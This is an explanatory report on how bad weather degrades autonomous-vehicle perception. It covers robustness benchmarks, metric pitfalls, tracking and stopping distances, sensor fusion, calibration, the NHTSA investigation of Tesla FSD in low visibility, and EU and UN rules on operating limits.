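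Newer tests also cover more tasks and conditions. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) compares five camera-lidar detectors under ten types of corruption. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) uses 13 combinations of camera and lidar faults to test networks that build a map of the road. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) supplements the simulated weather of KITTI-C with real fog, in which visibility is 20 to 100 metres.

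### Camera networks that work from above

Many camera-based systems combine the pictures from all around the car into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings from above. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *RoboBEV*, introduced a benchmark for such networks, and extended it to 33 of them in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024). It has eight corruptions at three severities. (They call their test set nuScenes-C as well, but it is a different set from Dong and colleagues'.)

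Their score is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with the accuracy of each detected object's position, size, orientation and movement. A network's resilience rate is the share of its clean NDS that it keeps under corruption. The table gives both in percent.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean NDS | Bright | Dark | Fog | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | ResNet | 42.2 | 95 | 66 | 93 | 45 | 63 |
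| BEVFormer | ResNet | 51.7 | 81 | 49 | 79 | 36 | 52 |
| SRCN3D | ResNet | 42.9 | 95 | 60 | 92 | 45 | 61 |
| SRCN3D | VoVNet | 42.1 | 92 | 54 | 90 | 59 | 51 |
| BEVDet | ResNet | 37.7 | 68 | 29 | 65 | 17 | 55 |
| BEVDet | Swin Transformer | 40.4 | 54 | 12 | 61 | 17 | 53 |

Snow and darkness harmed detection the most. BEVDet, which did worst in both, estimates a distance for every pixel and uses it to place the image's content on the map. The other three detectors in the table skip this step. Xie and colleagues found that the distance estimates of a related network, BEVDepth, changed most in snow and darkness, where its detection also suffered most. Faulty distance estimates are therefore a plausible cause of BEVDet's poor results, but BEVDet also used much smaller images and had not been pretrained on a driving task. Pretraining a version of BEVDet on such a task raised its resilience from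 29% to 37% in darkness but lowered it from 64% to 55% in fog.

Adding the simulated corruptions to the training pictures roughly doubled the scores of DETR3D and BEVFormer in simulated snow, to about 38% NDS. Xie and colleagues warn that this defeats the purpose of the benchmark. They also tried the method on real conditions with FCOS3D, another camera-based detector:

| Training | Test | mAP, ordinary training | mAP, with simulated corruptions |
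|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | Day | 30.5 | 30.7 |
| Daytime | Real night | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Dry weather | Dry | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| Dry weather | Real rain | 21.5 | 22.7 |

Detection at night improved by 64% in relative terms, but the detector still found almost nothing. Some classes may have had too few night examples for a fair score, which would exaggerate the drop in performance. Even so, training on simulated darkness did not work as a replacement for training on real night images.

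In real rain, FCOS3D lost about a quarter of its score, while Michaelis and colleagues' detector lost almost nothing and Tremblay and colleagues' lost about half. "Rain" in a dataset can mean a damp road or a lens covered in drops, so the label alone is not enough to predict the loss.

### Convolutional and transformer backbones

The two BEVDet networks in the table allow a fairly close comparison of a convolutional backbone with a transformer. Both used the same image size and the same class-balancing method during training, and neither had driving-related pretraining. The transformer version was better in clear conditions but much more sensitive to light. In darkness it kept 12% of its clear-condition score and fell to 4.9% NDS, while the ResNet version kept 29% and scored 11.0%. In snow the two were almost equal.

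This comparison covers only one pair of networks, and Xie and colleagues used published weights instead of training both networks themselves. Two convolutional backbones differed just as much in other conditions. In SRCN3D, VoVNet kept 59% of its score in snow and ResNet kept 45%, while ResNet was 10 points ahead under motion blur. The VoVNet version had also been trained to estimate distances, which may explain part of its advantage. The evidence supports testing each backbone in each condition, but not a general claim that either convolution or attention is more robust to weather.

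DETR3D and BEVFormer are hybrids, with a convolutional ResNet as their backbone and attention to combine its outputs from several cameras.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and distance

The class scores on ACDC suggest that people are among the road users that networks segment worst in bad weather. The table gives IoU in percent for the network trained on Cityscapes and for the same design after adaptation with FDA.

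| Class | Trained on Cityscapes | Adapted with FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| Car | 71.2 | 74.6 |
| Person | 43.1 | 47.0 |
| Bicycle | 35.8 | 39.5 |
| Motorcycle | 26.2 | 28.3 |
| Rider | 22.1 | 28.5 |

If the unadapted network wrongly labelled as many pixels "rider" as it missed, it found only about 36% of rider pixels, compared with 83% of car pixels under the same assumption. Part of this gap would exist even in clear weather, because riders are small, rare and easy to confuse with pedestrians. The table therefore shows which road users the network is most likely to segment poorly in bad weather, but not how much the weather contributes.

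Detection benchmarks often give less attention to road users such as cyclists than to cars. Dong and colleagues' main results on KITTI-C, for example, are for cars alone. Cars are large and rigid and return many lidar points, so a detector's score on cars is a poor estimate of its score on cyclists.

The evidence on how distance affects performance in bad weather is mostly indirect. In Michaelis and colleagues' tests, the largest loss was on Cityscapes, which has many small objects. Sakaridis and colleagues' fog training also helped most beyond 50 metres. Shrinking the input images adds to the problem. BEVDet reduces nuScenes images to 44% of their width, so a distant pedestrian 40 pixels tall shrinks to about 18 pixels, and a few snowflakes can cover most of her. Snow, drops on the lens and darkness can also hide someone close to the car, where there is least time to react.

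### When a good average is not safe

An average over corruptions hides results such as the 5% of its score that Lee and colleagues' standard detector kept in snow. Composite scores such as the NDS are even harder to interpret. The formula is

$$\mathrm{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\mathrm{mAP}+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_i)\big)\Big]$$

where the five errors $e_i$ concern position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked. Only objects that the detector finds contribute to these errors. Xie and colleagues tested TransFusion, a camera-lidar detector, with only the lidar points from a 90° sector ahead of the car. Its mAP fell from 64.5% to 3.4%, so it missed nearly everything, yet its NDS fell only from 68.9% to 34.7%. It kept half its score because it described the few objects it did find fairly well.

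Even a plain mAP barely changes when a detector misses the pedestrians in most danger. Suppose a test set has ten classes and 1,000 pedestrians, 20 of whom are directly in front of the car. If snow makes the detector miss only those 20, the average precision for pedestrians falls by about 2 points and the mAP by 0.2, for example from 68.0% to 67.8%. The detector would keep 99.7% of its mAP even though the car would hit 20 people if nothing else stopped it.

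The mAP can also stay the same when the car starts missing every pedestrian, because mAP depends only on the order of the detector's confidence values. Suppose a detector gives pedestrians a confidence of 0.8 and false alarms 0.3 in clear weather, and fog halves both. The order and the mAP don't change, but a car that accepts only boxes above 0.5 now ignores every pedestrian. A useful test would count missed pedestrians and cyclists at the threshold the car uses, separately for each distance.

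Sakaridis and colleagues address part of this problem with a score for ACDC that is higher when a network's confidence is high in clear parts of the picture and low in parts that annotators could not identify without help. A planner could slow down for a region marked as uncertain, but it has no reason to slow down for one confidently labeled "road".

Scores on separate pictures also don't show whether misses are brief or lasting, although tracking software can fill in only the brief ones. A detector that misses every pedestrian in a random tenth of the pictures finds 90% of them overall, and so does one that always misses the same tenth of pedestrians, perhaps because they wear dark coats. Telling these detectors apart requires labelled video, but the labelled pictures in an ACDC recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.

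## How a vehicle copes when its cameras see poorly

A car can stop for a pedestrian even if it fails to detect her in some images. Its tracking software can fill a short gap in detections using her position in earlier images. If the gap lasts, the planning software loses its record of her. The car can then avoid her only if another sensor detects her, or if it detects that its cameras are failing and slows down or alerts the driver in time.

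### From missed images to a missing pedestrian

A tracker stores a position $x$ and a velocity $v$ for each road user and predicts where each will be in the next image:

$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+v_t\,\Delta t$$

The tracker predicts where each road user will be next. If the detector outputs a box near that point, the tracker corrects its estimate. Otherwise, it keeps the prediction. Suppose snow hides a pedestrian who is walking towards the road at 1.4 metres per second. After half a second, her predicted position has moved 0.7 metres and is probably still good. After three seconds, it has moved more than 4 metres, so if she stopped at the kerb, the tracker now places her in the traffic lane. Trackers usually delete a road user after a set number of frames without a matching box, because otherwise the car would brake for people who are no longer there. But if the tracker deletes the hidden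 pedestrian, the planner treats the space she occupies as free.

Bad weather also delays the start of tracking. Many trackers wait for several detections in a row before they accept a new object, so that a single false detection doesn't make the car brake. The figures in the table are for a tracker that needs three detections in a row and a camera that takes 17 images a second, assuming that the chance of detection is the same in every image and independent of the other images.

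| Chance of a hit in each image | Images needed on average | Distance travelled at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 | 6 m |
| 50% | 14 | 23 m |
| 30% | 51 | 84 m |

In practice, a detector's misses are rarely independent. Consecutive images show the same pedestrian in a dark coat through the same fog, so the detector may miss her in all of them until she is close.

Some newer systems have no separate tracker. Tesla describes the software behind Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system, as an "end-to-end driving network", according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Such a network computes the car's path from the camera images without first producing a list of bounding boxes. It can still combine images over time, but it can't react to someone who leaves no trace in any of them.

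### Stopping from 100 km/h

A car at speed $v$ that starts braking after a delay $T$ and slows at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d=vT+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a car travels 14 metres during a system delay of 0.5 seconds. On a dry road, braking at 7 m/s² takes another 55 metres, for a total of 69. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the total is 110 metres. If the car leaves the braking to a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, the wet-road total rises to 166 metres.

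Rain, snow and fog can shorten the distance at which the car detects a pedestrian, and a slippery road lengthens its stopping distance. The next table gives the speed at which a car on the wet road would hit a pedestrian standing in its lane, depending on how far away she is when the car or driver detects her.

| Distance when first detected | Car brakes after 0.5 s | Driver brakes after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
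| 170 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 120 m | stops in time | 69 km/h |
| 80 m | 56 km/h | 94 km/h |
| 50 m | 79 km/h | 100 km/h |

If the driver can't see the pedestrian either, a warning at 100 km/h has to come about 6 seconds, or 166 metres, before the car would reach her. A warning one second before impact leaves 28 metres, which the car covers before the driver touches the brake.

The 2.5-second figure also applies only to a driver who is awake and fairly attentive. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla that hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. The investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

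### What radar and lidar add

A radar sends out radio waves and measures how long the echo takes and how far its frequency has shifted. The delay gives the distance to an object and the shift gives its closing speed, so the car doesn't have to estimate either from an image. Car radars commonly use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, several hundred times the size of a fog droplet, and such waves pass through fog almost unaffected.

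Radar's long wavelength limits its detail. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 4 metres at 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. A simple radar may therefore not be able to tell whether a stopped car is in the lane or beside it. Signs and bridges also return strong echoes, so designers of cruise control have often made the software ignore stationary echoes at high speed to prevent false braking. A pedestrian returns a much weaker echo than a car.

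Newer radars with more antennas also measure height and can distinguish objects separated by smaller angles. For *K-Radar*, Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) recorded about 35,000 radar frames on roads, some of them in fog, rain and snow. Their radar-based detector held up better in bad weather than a lidar-based one.

Lidar gives a far more detailed outline than radar, but its infrared light scatters in fog about as much as visible light does, and it has to make the journey twice:

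$$\text{share of the pulse that returns}\;\propto\; e^{-2\beta d}$$

In the fog described earlier, with a visibility of 150 metres, 14% of the light gets through 100 metres, and less than 2% remains after the round trip. The echo also weakens with distance, as it does in clear air. Lidar can detect very weak echoes, so it may still find the object, but droplets close to the sensor also send back echoes.

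| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Low sun or darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | distant objects lose contrast | drops on the glass blur the image | flakes hide objects, and snow covers markings | pixels saturate or receive too few photons |
| Lidar | weak echoes, false points from droplets | spray can look solid, and wet roads reflect pulses away | flakes produce false points, and slush blocks the sensor | works in darkness, with some noise from direct sun |
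| Radar | almost no loss | some loss in heavy rain | little loss in dry snow, more from wet snow on the cover | no effect |

No sensor in the table replaces the camera, because neither radar nor lidar can read a traffic light. But both can detect a solid object ahead when it isn't visible in the camera image.

### How fusion helps and misleads

Suppose that two sensors estimate the distance to the same pedestrian as $x_1$ and $x_2$, with typical errors of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average is

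$$\hat{x}=\frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2+x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Combining camera and radar measurements well requires an accurate estimate of each sensor's current error. In fog, for example, a camera network might estimate that a pedestrian is 80 metres away when the radar correctly measures 50. If the software assigns the camera an error of 10 metres and the radar an error of 1 metre, the combined estimate is 50.3 metres. If the camera network still outputs an error of 1 metre, as in clear weather, the combined estimate is 65 metres and the car starts braking 15 metres too late.

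The same problem arises in deciding whether anyone is there. If the camera misses 20% of pedestrians and the radar independently misses 30%, a car that brakes when either sensor detects someone will miss only 6% of pedestrians, while a car that waits for both to agree will miss 44%. Braking on either report also causes more false braking, so neither rule is simply safer.

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, tested sensor fusion in real bad weather. They drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with a camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera. The gated camera flashes infrared light and opens its shutter only when light returns from a chosen range of distances, which blocks most of the light scattered by nearby fog.

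Dense fog is rare, so they trained their network only on clear-weather data. All the sensors agree in clear weather, so an ordinary fusion network wouldn't learn from this data what to do when one of them fails. Their network instead weights each sensor by the entropy of each small patch of its data. The formula is the one Tent applies to a network's predictions, with the share of the patch's pixels at each brightness in place of the probabilities. A patch that is half dark coat and half bright wall has an entropy of 0.69. If fog turns the whole patch the same grey, its entropy is 0, and the network gives that sensor less weight there. With this weighting, the network outperformed other fusion methods in fog and snow it had never trained on.

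Entropy is an imperfect guide, because noise and snowflakes raise it without adding information about the road. It works best for fog, which removes variation. The gated camera is also special equipment, so the result doesn't show how well a car with only the usual sensors would do.

*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four kinds of sensor but weights them by distance and visibility. For distant pedestrians in fog, where stopping distance matters most, it improved average precision by 17.2 points over the next best method.

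Fusing camera and lidar data can also make detection worse. In Dong and colleagues' simulated fog, one camera-lidar detector scored far below a lidar-only detector because the corrupted pictures caused errors in the combined estimate. Training on clear data alone makes this more likely, unless the network has some measure of each sensor's condition.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons given by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. He said that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. He also said that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network, so cameras and an artificial neural network are the only way to a general solution.

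The first reason describes a real difficulty. When a low-resolution radar reports a bridge as an obstacle, the software has to choose between the radar and the camera, and a wrong choice means braking for nothing or ignoring a stopped lorry. But an additional sensor cannot reduce the information a car has, so it reduces performance only if the software combines the data badly. Musk's argument is therefore about the quality of Tesla's radar and fusion software in 2021. It is much weaker against a modern radar, or in fog, where the camera is noisier than the radar.

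*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that complaints about sudden slowing increased when Tesla switched to cameras alone. Removing radar should have had the opposite effect if radar had been causing many false alarms. The comparison is imperfect because complaints also increased after a recall over the same problem drew attention to it. They later fell, from 45 incidents in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation. So cars that rely on cameras alone don't necessarily brake falsely often, but we can't tell from complaints alone whether the software now misses more real obstacles.

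Musk's comparison with people shows that vision is enough for ordinary driving, at least when a human brain interprets it, but not that a particular camera matches the eye in glare or that today's networks match the brain. People also crash in fog, and Jalopnik asks why a carmaker would leave out technology that perceives the surroundings better than people can. Its claim that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar is right for radar but overstates how well lidar works in those conditions.

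Tesla also cites its crash figures, which *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* gives as 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with the active safety features on, and 0.66 million for the average US driver. No outside body has audited these figures, and they measure the system together with a supervising driver. They also combine all weather, and because most miles are driven in clear conditions, a system could have an excellent average and still be dangerous in fog.

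### Recognising a degraded image

A car whose cameras cannot see through fog can still respond safely if it detects the fog. It can detect degraded camera input by examining the image itself, the condition of the lens or the behaviour of the network, or by comparing the camera with other sensors.

Simple image-quality measures need little computation. One uses a 3×3 filter with −4 in the middle, +1 above, below and on either side, and 0 in the corners. It outputs zero on smooth surfaces and large values at fine detail, so if its outputs hardly vary across the image, the image is probably blurred or foggy. Another measure counts saturated pixels to detect glare. Both sometimes give wrong results. For example, the filter's outputs vary as little for a plain white lorry that fills the view as they do for fog, and noise and falling snow add so much fine detail that a badly corrupted image can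 be classed as sharp.

A blockage detector can use the car's movement. As the car drives, the scene changes, but mud or a drop of water on the lens stays in the same place in each image. Averaging many images blurs the scene and leaves the dirt visible. The method is slow, and it doesn't work while the car stands still. Condensation is harder to detect because it may cover the whole lens evenly. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that moisture can collect between the lens of a Tesla camera and its outer cover, and that the software sometimes fails to recognise it.

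The network's internal signals also contain evidence of poor visibility. Schneider and colleagues found that a network's error rose as the means and variances of its filter outputs shifted, so a car could monitor that shift and treat a large one as a warning. However, a new city or an unusual building may also cause a shift, even in perfect visibility.

A second type of sensor offers a more direct check. If the radar tracks a car 60 metres ahead and the camera network detects nothing on the road, at least one of them is wrong. A camera-only car lacks this check, though it can compare cameras whose views overlap. That helps with mud on one lens, but fog affects them all. Removing radar can therefore make a car worse at recognising poor visibility as well as coping with it.

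Whatever the method, the developer has to choose how much evidence triggers a warning. Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of driving, and a detector recognises 90% of the poor minutes but also gives a false warning in 2% of the clear ones. In 1,000 hours of driving, it warns correctly in 540 minutes and falsely in 1,188, so more than two thirds of its warnings are false. Drivers learn to ignore such a system. Raising the threshold makes warnings more credible, but the detector then misses more of the minutes when visibility is poor.

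### Networks that stay confident

The easiest warning sign to obtain would be the network's own confidence. Its probabilities are useful for this only if they match its accuracy, and that match often breaks down on corrupted images. Researchers measure the mismatch by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence and calculating

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

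where group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$. ECE stands for expected calibration error. If a network gives 100 predictions a probability of about 90% and only 60 are right, that group has a gap of 30 percentage points.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on clean and corrupted images, including ImageNet photographs with simulated corruptions at five severities. As the corruption increased, accuracy fell and calibration generally worsened with every method. A method that was well calibrated on clean images was not necessarily so on corrupted ones.

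Temperature scaling shows why. This common method divides the network's scores by a constant $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a network gives two classes scores of 4 and 1, the first class has a probability of 95% when $T$ is 1, 82% when it is 2 and 68% when it is 4. Developers choose $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of ordinary images. In fog, the network may be wrong far more often, but if it still produces scores of 4 and 1, this $T$ gives the same confidence as before.

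Ensembles did best overall in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison. An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. The networks tend to agree on clear images but may disagree on corrupted ones. For example, if five networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 95%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, the ensemble's prediction is 59%, which is much less certain than the first network's 95%. About five networks gave most of the benefit, but running five takes about five times the computation of running one, and few cars have that much computing power to spare.

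How overconfident a neural network is depends on its design and training. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest networks of the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that distribution shift harmed their calibration less than that of earlier networks. Training with AugMix also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Other designs remain unreliable, such as the camera-lidar network in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, whose uncertainty estimates were lowest when the corruption was severe.

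Even a well-calibrated detector may give no warning when it misses a pedestrian, because it assigns confidence values only to the boxes it outputs. A planner that checks only those values would treat the road as empty.

### The US investigation of Full Self-Driving

On 17 October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's FSD recognises poor visibility and gives drivers the warning they need to take over. Drivers have to supervise FSD at all times. In one of the crashes, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian.

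NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, its second stage, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, records nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. A second NHTSA summary of the same title (2026) opened the new stage, which covers six more incidents that may be related and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not the system has failed in them.

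According to the summaries, the handover to the driver failed. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Based on the stopping-distance example, a driver at motorway speed would need the alert several seconds earlier. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Both failures can occur in the tracking example, but NHTSA does not explain how they arose in Tesla's software.

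Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began moving to cameras alone. It started developing an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented those three, and it suggests that Tesla expected no effect on the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

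The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, or compare it with the rate for human drivers in the same conditions, without knowing how many miles FSD covered in glare or fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not by weather.

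NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) defines the alleged defect as a failure of degradation detection, in reduced visibility, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". It names glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions. Ordinary rain and darkness are largely outside the definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Falling snow could fit, but NHTSA doesn't list it among the conditions in the nine crashes.

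Several of NHTSA's requests concern the problems described above. The agency asks how much time passes between the appearance of an obstruction, its recognition, the alert and the moment FSD hands over control. It requests the hits, misses and false alarms of two Tesla programs, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training data. It also asks whether updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility changed the number of real hazards that FSD missed.

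In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying but real warnings easier to overlook, and NHTSA wants to know what testing supported the change. It also asks whether Tesla's advertising matches what the system can do. Its examples include a Tesla post claiming that FSD can drive "in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

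In one request, NHTSA asks for the tests and messages behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency calls the document particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document is not public, and its title does not show that Tesla's engineers knew radar would have prevented the crashes. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. Electrek reports that Tesla removed radar against the advice of its own engineers, which makes the literal reading more plausible but does not confirm it.

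Tesla's main technical answer to glare is what it calls "direct photon-counting". In April 2025 it said that this eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its camera system. Using the sensor's raw measurements could preserve differences in brightness that later image processing would discard, but it could not restore detail where the sensor has saturated or remove fog or dust. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature, how Tesla tested it and whether it would have helped in each crash.

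Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the crashes. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public version of Tesla's reply, and no announcement of a recall or of the end of the investigation. Regulators have therefore not established a defect. TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) notes that an engineering analysis can be the basis for seeking a recall. Electrek reports that this stage usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

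Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 in November 2026 with a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes the images. It claims that this improved the rate of "critical interventions" by a factor of 25. It has not defined that term or said what it is comparing against. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list better speed handling in bad weather, but also less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. Slowing down in fog would shorten the stopping distance, but a less attentive driver would lengthen it again whenever the car needed help.

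Nothing published so far links the crashes to a reliance on texture over shape. NHTSA's documents do not identify which features Tesla's network uses, and glare or thick fog can hide an object's outline as well as its surface detail. If the vehicle ahead was not visible in the image, even a network that recognized shapes perfectly would have missed it.

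## Limits on operation and the evidence for safety

No network can detect a pedestrian who doesn't show up in the sensor data, so a developer also has to decide in which weather the car should not drive. The conditions in which an automated system is designed to work are called its operational design domain (ODD). ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), a standard for describing such domains, includes weather and lighting along with road types, junctions and traffic. With a narrower domain, the developer has less to prove, but the car can drive less often.

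### Setting a weather limit

A limit on visibility depends on how far away the car detects people and how much distance it needs to stop. Suppose tests show that a car reliably detects pedestrians at half the visibility distance. Solving the earlier stopping-distance formula for speed gives the fastest it can drive and still stop within a distance $d$:

$$v=-aT+\sqrt{a^2T^2+2ad}$$

With a delay $T$ of 0.5 seconds and braking $a$ of 4 m/s² on a wet road, the results are:

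| Visibility | Pedestrian detected at | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 75 m | 81 km/h |
| 100 m | 50 m | 65 km/h |
| 50 m | 25 m | 44 km/h |

On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this car could operate down to a visibility of 100 metres with some margin. On a motorway, a car driving at 44 km/h in fog is a hazard to the traffic behind it, so the developer would need to set a higher minimum visibility there.

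Rain rate is easier to specify than visibility but a poorer guide to what the camera can see. A car in light rain behind a lorry may get more water on its lens than one in heavy rain on an empty road. A developer could therefore combine a maximum rain rate with a direct check of the sensors' current range. For example, if the camera normally detects a mapped road sign from 120 metres but today detects it only from 60 metres, visibility has probably fallen. Rain sensors, lidar echoes from droplets and weather forecasts provide further evidence.

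All these measurements contain errors. If the visibility estimate can be 20 metres too high, a car that needs at least 100 metres of visibility has to respond when the estimate falls to 120. The developer also needs a higher threshold for resuming than for stopping, or the car will stop and start repeatedly as fog drifts across the road.

### What the car does at the limit

The mildest response is to slow down. If a person is in the driver's seat, the car can also alert them to take over, as long as it does so early enough. A driverless car has to bring itself to a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre.

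*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's requirements for fully automated vehicles, allows a vehicle with both manual and automated modes to switch between them only at a standstill. For the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place. Braking from 100 km/h within that limit takes at least 7 seconds and 96 metres.

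In thick fog, even the safest available place to stop may be dangerous. A car that stops in its lane can be hit from behind by a driver who sees it too late. The regulation therefore also requires the car to anticipate leaving its domain, so that it can, for instance, take an exit before the fog thickens.

### Hazards without a fault

A car can hit a pedestrian even though every part of it works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022), a standard on what it calls the safety of the intended functionality, deals with such hazards. A broken camera is a fault and comes under a different standard, ISO 26262. A working camera whose images the network misinterprets in snow comes under ISO 21448, which divides the route to an accident into steps:

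| Step | Example in snow |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Falling snow covers parts of a pedestrian and lowers her contrast |
| Functional insufficiency | The network depends on the details that the snow has hidden, and misses her |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake |
| Harm | She is in the car's path and nothing else prevents the collision |

The functional insufficiency can lie outside the network. If the image contains no evidence of the pedestrian, the insufficiency is in the choice of sensors, or in a specification that allows the car to drive in such weather.

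ISO 21448 also sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Tests on snowy images can show that a known situation is hazardous, and better training or a tighter operating limit can then make it safe. Hazardous situations that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with because nobody has written a test for them. ImageNet-C covers only known conditions, so even a perfect score on it would give little evidence about unknown ones.

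### European and international rules

The European Commission's regulation covers the same kind of hazard under the name "operational safety". Possible causes include missed detections, fog, rain and sunlight. A vehicle must recognise rain, snow, fog, mist and light intensity, detect when conditions are no longer within its limits, and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The manufacturer must also document how the vehicle stays safe when ice, water, dust or bad weather affects its performance.

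The manufacturer chooses the operating limits. The performance requirements contain no maximum rain rate or minimum visibility, so two approved vehicles may stop in quite different weather.

One requirement applies "independently of environmental conditions". When another road user cuts in at a speed difference of 60 km/h, the car must avoid a collision if more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact. That figure assumes braking at 6 m/s². If packed snow limits braking to 2 m/s², the same calculation gives 4.4 seconds. Driving more slowly doesn't resolve the conflict, because the required time also falls with speed. A manufacturer would have to exclude such roads or justify different assumptions, which the regulation permits.

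The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the system does not increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, compared with manually driven vehicles in similar situations. If fog is one of those scenarios, a good record in sunshine cannot compensate for increased risk in fog.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated parking but left the weather requirements unchanged. The EU still limits other fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year.

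On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules take two forms, a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation, which belong to separate treaties. The draft technical regulation requires manufacturers to state the weather and lighting in which their system is meant to operate, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

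The UN rules rely more on a safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after approval than on pass/fail tests, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case lets a manufacturer fit its evidence to its own weather limits, but the outcome then depends on whether the approval authority can spot a weak argument. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) listed it for discussion in September.

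Neither text has direct legal force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. Each country is expected to start its own process to incorporate some or all of the global technical regulation, according to a US notice in the Federal Register.

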